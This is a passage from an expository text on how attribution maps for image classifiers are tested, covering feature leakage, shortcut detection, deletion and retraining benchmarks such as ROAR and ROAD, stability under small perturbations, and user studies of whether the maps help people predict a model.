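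Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a simple fully connected network on these pictures. Both were right 99.99% of the time. Blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions, so the networks were clearly using the digit, but their gradient maps highlighted the square as well.

The researchers suspected that the maps marked places where the digit appeared in other pictures. They called this feature leakage and tested for it with a second dataset in which the digit was always on top. The gradients of networks trained on this dataset highlighted the digit and left the square dark. The square was just as conspicuous as before, so visual salience can't explain the difference.

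Leakage makes sense because a gradient measures how the score would change if the pixels changed. If a digit can appear in the lower block, drawing a few strokes of a 0 there would change the score, so the score is sensitive to those pixels even when they contain only the square. The gradient correctly reflects this sensitivity, but it misleads a user who wants to know which part of this particular picture produced the score.

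Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for simpler data. Each input has $d$ blocks, and one block from the first half contains the signal, with only a little noise elsewhere. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, they showed that there is a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes whose gradient $g_j$ in block $j$ satisfies

$$\lVert g_j \rVert = c > 0 \ \text{ for } j \leq d/2, \qquad \lVert g_j \rVert = 0 \ \text{ for } j > d/2$$

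The gradient correctly gives no weight to the half that never contains a signal, but within the other half it gives the block with the signal exactly the same weight as the blocks without it.

For example, suppose an input has ten numbers, all zero except for a 1 or −1 somewhere in the first five, whose sign is the label. The score $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ classifies every input correctly. If the signal is in $x_3$, the gradient is still 1 for each of the first five numbers. Multiplying the gradient by the input would fix the map here, since the other four numbers are zero. So although this operation favours bright pixels, it also removes absent features. In BlockMNIST, however, the square is not zero, and Shah and colleagues found leakage there in integrated gradients, LRP, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and a method that covers patches of the picture.

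Natural photographs have no known answer of this kind, so Shah and colleagues devised a measure called DiffROAR. They rank the pixels of every picture by the size of the gradient and make two new datasets. One keeps only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each picture, and the other keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent. They train a new network on each dataset and compare their accuracy on test pictures masked in the same way:

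$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}_{\text{top } k} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{bottom } k}$$

A positive value means the high-scored pixels contain more usable information about the label than the low-scored ones. A random ranking gives zero on average.

The plain gradient did well for a simple network on photographs of house numbers, but on pictures of clothes it was no better than a random ranking. For ResNets on natural photographs (CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet), the value was negative whenever $k$ was below about 40, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful to a new network than those with the smallest.

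Adversarially trained networks gave much better results. Their training images include small changes chosen to mislead them, so they learn not to react to them. DiffROAR was positive for these networks on all four datasets and generally rose with the size of the changes. With a DenseNet-121 and $k = 20$, DiffROAR was about −5 percentage points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training. On BlockMNIST, the maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

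DiffROAR is indirect because it measures what a new network can learn from the pixels and relies on the assumption that the original network learned the same features. The BlockMNIST result doesn't need that assumption and is more convincing. Adversarial training doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing network, because it produces a different network, usually with lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

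### Tests in which the maps tracked the shortcut

Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or plain gradients. Grad-CAM weights feature maps and never multiplies by pixel values, so their results may not apply to it. They also discarded the signs of the attributions, which might have shown whether the watermark counted towards "dog" or against it. In the 2018 randomisation tests, the verdict on integrated gradients depended on whether the signs were kept.

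A small test in a textbook covers the two missing methods. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained a network to tell cats from cars using 300 small pictures of each. He then trained a second network on the same pictures after adding a white square of five by five pixels to the top left corner of every car. For each test picture he checked whether the highest point of the map fell inside the square:

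| Network | Accuracy without square | Accuracy with square | Plain gradient peaks on square | Grad-CAM peaks on square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | 86.5% | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | 63.0% | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |

Neither method gave the white corner square the highest score for the network that had not learned to use it, even though the square stands out in the image. If visual salience determined where these maps peak, we would expect the square to score highest.

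However, Birchfield's test is much easier than Clark and colleagues' study. The square appeared on every car, while the watermark indicated the correct answer only 80% of the time, so the second network could rely almost entirely on the square. Birchfield also recorded only the map's highest point. A watermark whose pixels score twice the average can look prominent without containing that point, so a network might pass his test and still produce the kind of map that Clark and colleagues warn about. The test also used only one network of each kind, too few to establish that Grad-CAM generally avoids the problem. On other networks, Grad-CAM can mark regions that provably have no effect on the output.

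Birchfield also made maps of pictures without the square. For the network that relied on the square, the plain gradient still peaked in the empty corner in 56% of pictures, and Grad-CAM did so in 92%. He counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, because the map reveals the shortcut even when the square is missing. This may be an example of feature leakage, but the map may also be faithful, since for this network an empty corner is evidence that the picture shows a cat. A user who didn't know about the square would see a highlighted patch of background and have to work out why.

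The horse photographs provide another exception to the salience account. Lapuschkin and colleagues mapped both the neural network and the Fisher vector classifier, using LRP-αβ with the settings that Clark and colleagues later adopted. Erasing the watermark changed neither the network's prediction nor its map, so this method does not mark every conspicuous watermark. The network had first been trained on ImageNet, whereas Clark and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on 6,720 pictures. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of network, and the effect may well be weaker in others.

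*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) repeated the horse experiment with another neural network, VGG16, and a version of LRP that gives a range of scores for each pixel. The watermark scored highly even at the 5th percentile of its range, which the paper takes as confirmation that the network used the watermark. Given Clark and colleagues' results, a high score is not enough to show that. A better test would be to erase the watermark and run the network again.

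### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Birchfield knew where to look, but in practice an engineer often doesn't know that a shortcut exists. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether maps help in that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three shortcuts in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

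They confirmed each shortcut by adding it to pictures that a network had assigned to other classes. If this changed the prediction to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time, they counted the network as relying on the shortcut. Their comparison networks responded to any shortcut less than 10% of the time.

One measure compared each map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using the similarity index SSIM. A useful method should match the ideal map closely for networks that rely on the tag and poorly for the others:

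| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, network does not | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked a visible tag when the network relied on it. But they resembled the ideal map almost as much when the network ignored the tag, and for dogs the plain gradient map resembled it slightly more in that case. This supports Clark and colleagues and conflicts with Birchfield's result for plain gradients. The difference may come from the measure, because SSIM compares whole pictures, and an ideal map that is blank outside the tag will resemble any map that is mostly dark. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, which has no outline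 for a map to pick out.

A user who doesn't know about the tag may inspect only pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also compared the maps that the two kinds of network produced for untagged pictures. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the networks' maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The maps from the first three methods differed between networks, but an engineer usually has only one network and couldn't infer a hospital tag from a somewhat different map of an untagged hand.

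They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier, and the median was still 3 when the researchers also warned them about possible shortcuts. Only people who received both a warning and TCAV scores, which measure the influence of a named concept, gave a median of 2.

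*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts effectively. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation detect them.

The horse watermark is a counterexample, since nobody suspected it until they saw the maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a way to search for such cases, called spectral relevance analysis. It groups the maps of a whole class by similarity so that a person can look at a few typical maps from each group. For horses, it separated maps that marked the horse and rider, maps that marked the hurdles, and two groups that marked the watermark, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones.

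The same analysis found a shortcut in the neural network's aeroplane class that people had missed when they inspected the maps by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the missing strips by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures these strips were usually plain blue sky. They barely stand out, but the network had learned to use them. When Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the strips in other ways, the network's output changed strongly.

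## What happens when the image is changed?

Erasing a watermark checks one region that someone already suspects. Deletion and insertion tests extend this idea to a whole map by changing parts of the picture in order of their ranking in the map and recording how the network's output changes. Stability tests instead make a change that should not matter and check whether the map stays the same.

### Deletion and insertion

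*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) popularised the usual versions. The deletion test removes pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. The map's score is the area under this curve, and a lower score is better because removing important pixels should make the probability fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher score is better.

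Suppose a photograph of a dog has four equal patches showing the dog's head, its body, grass and sky. One map ranks them in that order and another in the reverse order. The probability of "dog" might change like this:

| Patches removed | Map that ranks the head first | Map that ranks the sky first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

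Each step covers a quarter of the picture. On the first curve, the averages of neighbouring values are 0.6, 0.2, 0.05 and 0, so the area is 0.25 × 0.85, or about 0.21. The second curve has an area of about 0.69, so the first map is better.

As with a baseline, the tester has to decide what a missing pixel looks like. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region restored to a plain canvas might look like a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred picture. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

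On a ResNet-50, RISE, which was introduced in the same paper as the deletion and insertion tests, scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE covers random parts of the picture thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class probability high. This probably gives it an advantage, because the tests also measure the network's output on partly covered pictures.

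According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion test favours maps that mark a few regions sharply, while the insertion test favours more spread-out maps, which restore helpful context. The paper prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the original picture.

In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) got conflicting results on brain scans. Their method, which combines a coarse and a finer layer, had the best insertion score of the ten they compared, 0.847 against 0.823 for Grad-CAM. But its deletion score was worse, 0.510 against 0.465. They attribute this to the deletion test, because a detailed map removes scattered pixels, which they argue damages a scan less than removing one solid patch. This is plausible, and their method had no such disadvantage on ordinary photographs. They did not test the explanation, though, and the insertion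 test also uses unnatural scans.

### Retraining after removal

Sundararajan and colleagues had objected that deleting pixels can change the output just because the training pictures had none missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on pictures damaged the same way, it reached 63.5%. The damaged pictures still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

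Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It makes a map for every training and test picture, replaces the highest-scored pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the result. The better the map, the lower the new network's accuracy should be. Hooker and colleagues did this for 18 kinds of map on three datasets, training five networks each time. These are some of their results on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed:

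| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from plain gradients | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, from plain gradients | 10.4% |

Removing the pixels that integrated gradients scored highest lowered the model's accuracy less than removing random pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Like SmoothGrad, they use maps from noisy copies of the picture, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

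Part of the failure comes from how the pixels were ranked. Hooker and colleagues used signed values, so strong evidence against the class came last and stayed in the picture. When they squared the attributions before ranking, the three basic methods did slightly better than random. That is still a poor result, but ranking by squared values is a fairer test of maps that people read by the strength of their colours.

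A deeper problem with both ROAR and DiffROAR is that they test a new network instead of the original. If two regions carry the same information and the original network uses only one, a faithful map marks that one. Removing it may not lower the new network's accuracy, because the new network can learn to use the other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend removing pixels in several stages, so that accuracy falls once both regions are gone.

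An artificial dataset in their paper illustrates the difference between the two networks. Each example has 16 features:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label is whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $a$ are non-zero, so only four of the 16 features carry the signal, but all 16 contain the shared noise $\eta$. Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, removing these features quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until they started removing the informative features. They conclude that ROAR correctly exposes a bad ranking. But the uninformative features are suppressors, so the original model does depend on them. ROAR correctly identifies which features carry information about the label, but not which ones this model uses.

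### Smooth maps have an advantage

Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) both applied ROAR to CIFAR-10. In both studies, Grad-CAM was among the best methods and integrated gradients did badly. In the 2021 study, accuracy with integrated gradients did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. That paper's own method scored slightly below Grad-CAM, but smoothing its maps closed the gap.

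Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, investigated why smoothing helps. They compared two rankings that know nothing about the network, one removing random pixels and the other removing a single random rectangle. The table gives accuracy after retraining on photographs of 200 bird species:

| Share of picture removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
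| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can reconstruct scattered pixels from their neighbours after they are removed, but removing a rectangle may hide a whole object, such as a bird. ROAR therefore gives better ratings to maps whose high scores form solid patches, even if those patches are in the wrong place.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from several methods. If $Z$ stands for the network and the attribution method, $X$ for the picture, $A$ for the map and $\tilde{A}$ for the blurred map, then

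$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \leq I(Z; A \mid X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Without any blurring, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. Squared Grad-CAM maps gained little from blurring, because they were already coarse.

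These results weaken the support that ROAR appears to give Grad-CAM. A fair comparison would use random patches similar in size and smoothness to Grad-CAM's maps, since outperforming scattered random pixels is only weak evidence for the method. The poor scores of integrated gradients are harder to dismiss, because the removed pixels are scattered whether they are chosen by integrated gradients or at random.

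### Hiding the hole

Retraining introduces another error, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) identified in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the test cuts it out and leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network learns to tell the side from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores badly even though it marked the right region.

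Rong and colleagues express this as an identity. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the set of removed pixels and $x'$ the picture after filling the hole:

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The term on the left determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the hole, and the third is the part of that information that the filled picture conceals. In the example, the remaining pixels contain no information about the class, and the shape of the hole identifies it completely, which is one bit. If the hole is plainly visible, the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the filling hides it perfectly, the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and the test credits the map correctly.

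The ROAD ("remove and debias") test fills the holes left by removed pixels with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels. This makes the rankings of attribution methods depend less on whether the test removes the highest-scored or the lowest-scored pixels first, an arbitrary choice that had often reversed the rankings. Retraining made little difference to the results with this filling, so ROAD skips it and saves about 99% of the computation.

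ROAD still favours smooth maps. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring improved its scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### How far to trust the scores

Later studies support some of these tests better than others. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) constructed obviously useless maps and checked which measures scored them poorly. One map sets every pixel to 0.5, except for one at 0 and one at 1.

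This map does well on Average Drop, a common measure that multiplies the picture by the map and records how much of the class probability is lost. Multiplying by 0.5 only darkens the picture, and the network usually still recognises it. The map also does well on ADCC, a combined measure intended to catch such tricks. ADCC is the harmonic mean of three quantities: the probability retained, the share of the map that is inactive, and the correlation between the map and a new one made from the masked picture. If darkening costs 10% of the probability and the two odd pixels stay where they are, the score is

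$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.9} + \frac{1}{0.5} + \frac{1}{1}} \approx 0.73$$

On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks, the useless map scored about as well as real methods on both measures, but ROAD gave it a low score. The version of ROAD used here takes the probability left after removing the lowest-scored pixels and subtracts the probability left after removing the highest-scored ones. When nearly all the scores are equal, the two removals lower the probability by similar amounts, so the difference is small.

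Domeniconi and colleagues also made pictures for which the correct map was known, by placing coloured shapes on busy backgrounds that had no connection with the label. Average Drop agreed least with the correct maps, and their own measure, ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop, agreed best. On a second artificial dataset, plain ROAD did about as well. ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, so it can't distinguish a map with one intense spot from a map with a broad glow if both rank the pixels identically.

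The choice of filling can matter even more in medicine. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested maps of a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced a patch with a fixed value, and the fourth, attention masking, stopped the transformer from using the patch at all. Lower deletion scores are better:

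| Map | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

Filling with the black value, which was far outside the range of real scans, made every method look about as good as a random map. With attention masking, Grad-CAM was clearly better than random. The same two methods led in every column, and the differences between them were within the margin of error, although Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods depends on the filling. The more serious problem is that a bad filling can hide the difference between a useful map and a random one. Attention masking avoids this but works only for transformers.

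Some attention maps, unlike Grad-CAM's, are the same for every class, so the researchers also compared the methods after averaging each one's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind the simplest attention map at 0.407. They infer that part of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from being computed for a specific class. However, the averaged version also handled negative gradients differently, which may have affected its score. In practice, someone who asks why a scan was labelled malignant also wants a map for that class.

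Poolpol and colleagues warn that scores may also depend on the size of the removed patches and on whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one, though they varied neither. Their network was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking may differ for a stronger model. A good deletion score is only weakly related to whether a map helps people predict what a model will do.

### Small changes that move the map

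Stability tests try to change the map without changing the output. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for alterations to a photograph that would change the map as much as possible while remaining invisible to a person and leaving the predicted label the same. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) reproduces examples from the paper, including maps from plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. In each, the colour moved from the object to parts of the picture that a person would consider irrelevant.

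A two-pixel network shows how this can happen. Suppose the class score is the larger of the two values:

$$S = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

For the picture (0.51, 0.50), the gradient is (1, 0), and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives (0.51, 0). For (0.50, 0.51), the gradient is (0, 1) and integrated gradients gives (0, 0.51). The two pictures look the same and both score 0.51, but all the attribution has moved from the first pixel to the second.

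Both maps are correct, because the first pixel sets the score in one picture and the second pixel sets it in the other. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou make the similar point that a plain gradient map measures sensitivity at one exact input, and altering the image changes that input. The instability comes at least partly from the model. But that doesn't help a doctor who treats the map as the reason for a diagnosis, since an invisible change in the scan could have produced a different reason for the same diagnosis.

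People can also alter a model so that its maps mislead while its predicted labels stay the same, as Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) note in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*.

### A constant that cancels out

The map can change even when the network computes the same thing. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) test for this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* by adding a constant to every input and adjusting the network to cancel it.

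Take a linear network with two pixels, $S = 2x_1 + x_2$, and the picture (0.1, 0.8). The score is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and gradient times input gives attributions of 0.2 and 0.8. Now store every pixel with 1 added, so the picture becomes (1.1, 1.8), and subtract 3 inside the network:

$$S' = 2x'_1 + x'_2 - 3 = 2.2 + 1.8 - 3 = 1$$

The two networks give the same output for every picture. The plain gradient is (2, 1) for both, but gradient times input now gives 2.2 for the first pixel and 1.8 for the second. The first pixel has gone from less important to more important.

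In general, adding a constant $c_i$ to pixel $i$ adds $w_i c_i$ to its attribution, where $w_i$ is its weight. If the constants form a picture, such as a faint pattern, the pattern can appear in the map although it has no influence on any prediction. Deep networks have the same problem, because the first layer can absorb the shift:

$$W(x + c) + (b - Wc) = Wx + b$$

Every later activation is then identical, so Grad-CAM, which uses only those activations and their gradients, gives the same map for both networks.

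Integrated gradients depends on the baseline. In the second network, a baseline of zero gives attributions of 2.2 and 1.8. Completeness holds, because these add up to 4, the change in output from −3 to 1. If the baseline shifts with the pictures, to (1, 1), the attributions return to 0.2 and 0.8. The defence is the same as for inverted colour codes. But software often subtracts an average colour from each picture before the network receives it, so a baseline of zero may mean grey instead of black without the user noticing. Gradient times input has no explicit baseline to correct.

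### Do stability tests compare the right pictures?

*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that many stability tests penalize the attribution method for the model's weaknesses. The tests treat two images as similar if their pixels are close, but the network may treat them very differently. In one demonstration, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made a network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. A faithful map should change if the prediction changes. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou required the label to stay the same, but the class score can still change a lot when the label doesn't.

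Kiourti and colleagues count a picture $\tilde{x}$ as similar to $x$ only if both the pixels and the score $F_y$ for the predicted class are close:

$$\lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_2 \leq \rho, \qquad |F_y(\tilde{x}) - F_y(x)| \leq \delta$$

They trained a small image generator to produce such pictures and measured how far the attributions moved on average. To check whether the measure depends on the model, they compared well-trained networks with badly trained ones. An older measure ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth for the badly trained one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on each dataset.

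Their criticism of the older tests is convincing, but the new measure doesn't fully separate the method's behaviour from the model's. In the network that takes the larger of two pixels, the two pictures are close and have equal scores, so they count as similar. The measure would penalise both maps, although both are correct. The measure as defined also depends on scale, so dividing all of a method's attributions by ten would make the method look ten times more stable.

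Stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since even a blank map would be perfectly stable, and the two can also conflict. In the same experiments, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but did worst on a measure that compares attributions with the effect of removing pixels. Integrated gradients was less stable but did better on that measure.

### Training for steadier maps

If the instability comes partly from the model, training a different model might reduce it. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found that networks that resist adversarial changes tend to have clearer gradient maps, with recognisable structures from the picture. Adversarially trained networks also did better than ordinary ones in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

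Bhusal and colleagues give a simple reason to expect a connection. For a network with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, the plain gradient changes between two pictures by at most

$$\sup_z |H''(z)| \, \lVert w \rVert^2 \, \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

The second derivative $H''$ measures how sharply the function bends, so a function that bends less has steadier gradients. A similar bound holds for integrated gradients. Neither bound covers deep networks, so the evidence for those comes from experiments.

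The researchers trained some networks normally, some adversarially, and some adversarially with an added smoothing block. This block blurs the feature maps after an early layer, mixes them and adds the result to the originals. Adversarial training, with or without smoothing, concentrated the attribution maps on fewer pixels and made them change less when the researchers added noise to the images. ROAD scores generally stayed about the same or improved.

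A second measure of stability compares the change in the map with the change in the network's class scores, and lower values are better. The table gives some of the results for plain gradients:

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clothes | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ten ImageNet classes | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
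| Instability relative to scores, clothes | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Instability relative to scores, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Instability relative to scores, ten ImageNet classes | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

On this measure, smoothing restores only part of the stability that adversarial training takes away, and hardly any on CIFAR-10, although Bhusal and colleagues say that it restores stability. The ordinary network had the lowest value on all three datasets, for integrated gradients as well. The loss of accuracy is a more serious obstacle, because few hospitals would accept a classifier that makes several times as many mistakes just to get a steadier map.

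The researchers also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps from the three kinds of network on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarial ones and 3.33 with smoothing. The averages for whether the map made them trust the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand.

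One student wrote that such a map "better matches the object", which is a judgement of plausibility. The students did not have to predict what the networks would do or find the networks' mistakes. They trusted the classifications of the less accurate networks more.

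## Do attribution maps help people predict a model?

Some studies, like that of Bhusal and colleagues, collect ratings of trust to judge a map, while others measure only whether people like it. In *AIM* (2025), participants saw two Grad-CAM maps of the same picture, one from an ordinary network and one from the paper's modified network, and chose the modified network's map 70.7% of the time. People can like a map, and trust a model more because of it, without learning anything about how the model behaves.

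A harder test is to ask people what the model will do with a new picture. Someone who knows that a network identifies wolves by the snow can predict that it will label a husky in the snow a wolf. Another test is whether a map helps people make better decisions, such as when to accept the model's answer. Being able to predict the model isn't enough for that, because a person may correctly predict that a network will output "kit fox" and still not know whether the animal is one.

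### An experiment on predicting the model

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and trained them to predict an image classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Some also saw an attribution map for each picture they studied, and others did not. Nobody saw maps of the test pictures, because a map that just encoded the predicted class could allow perfect predictions without teaching anyone how the classifier works.

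Each person worked with only one kind of map and could look back at the five training examples during the tests. Colin and colleagues excluded people who failed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions or an attention check. This left 242, 240 and 241 participants in the three tasks, about 30 for each kind of training.

They measured the benefit of a method after $K$ training pictures by

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\left(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\right)}{P\left(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\right)}$$

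where $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer for a new picture, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person trained with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person trained on the same pictures without them. The overall Utility score combines the three rounds. In the first task, for example, people trained with Grad-CAM averaged 82.5% over the three tests and the no-explanation group averaged 61.6%, which gives a Utility score of 1.34.

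The tasks differed in what there was to learn:

- **Husky or wolf.** The network had learned a shortcut and judged the animal by its background, such as snow or grass. The task comes from the paper that introduced LIME, which asked people whether they trusted the network.
- **Leaf family.** The network told apart two plant families that have similar leaf shapes, so people had to notice finer features such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
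- **Kit fox or red fox.** An ordinary ImageNet classifier often confused these two species, and people had to learn when it would go wrong.

In the husky and fox tasks, the network misclassified half of the pictures, so anyone who always named the animal correctly would have matched the network's answer only half the time.

These are the Utility scores, with an asterisk where people did significantly better than the no-explanation group:

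| Map shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaf family | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers patches and records the change) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Visual salience, ignoring the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

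Later summaries of this research are more negative than its results. The abstract of the CRAFT paper refers to the "limited practical value" of attribution methods. Fel, who worked on both studies, calls them "of little use in understanding the models", but adds that they are good enough for finding biases in simple settings. Some maps helped people in two of the three tasks, and one of those, the leaf task, was not especially simple. People averaged 75.2% on it without maps and 84.8% with plain gradient maps.

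No method was best on every task. The plain gradient was among the least useful maps for huskies and among the most useful for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that usefulness depends on the size of the features. A plain gradient map breaks a large patch of snow into scattered specks, which makes it hard to see that the whole background matters. Grad-CAM shows the patch clearly, but its grid is too coarse to show the veins of a leaf. SmoothGrad was the only method with a significant benefit in both tasks.

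### The group that saw visual salience

The last row of the table shows a control group, who saw a map computed from the picture alone that marked whatever stood out visually. Colin and colleagues included this group because any coloured map might make people pay closer attention to the task. They point out that earlier studies of this kind had no such control.

The salience map did not help. The control group scored 0.95 on the huskies, 1.02 on the leaves and 0.94 on the foxes, so extra attention can't explain the benefits of the other maps.

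On the huskies, people who trained with Grad-CAM maps scored 1.34, compared with 0.95 for the control group. This is good evidence that attribution maps show more than what catches the eye. If Grad-CAM showed only that, the two groups should have scored about the same. People must have learned something about this network from the Grad-CAM maps that a visual salience map did not show.

The husky task is well suited to showing this difference because the animal usually stands out, while the network relied on the background. If a network relies on the most conspicuous object, a faithful map and a salience map mark the same place, so comparing them reveals no difference. Grad-CAM's lead was much smaller on the leaves (1.10 against 1.02), and it scored slightly below the control group on the foxes.

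The result is also weaker evidence about other methods. Clark and colleagues concluded from their watermark experiments that attributions do not primarily reflect model behaviour, but they did not test Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients, which they did test, scored 1.15 on the huskies, above the control group but not significantly above the no-explanation group. Grad-CAM maps could reveal a strong shortcut like the snow while integrated gradients maps of a weaker one mostly follow brightness.

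### Why did the maps fail on the foxes?

Colin and colleagues tested three possible reasons why no map helped with the foxes.

If the maps did not reflect what the network used, people would have learned the wrong rules from them. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with a deletion test and compared it with the Utility scores. The maps were not noticeably less faithful on the foxes. Across the tasks, faithfulness was weakly and, if anything, negatively related to Utility. Two other measures, including the insertion test, predicted Utility no better.

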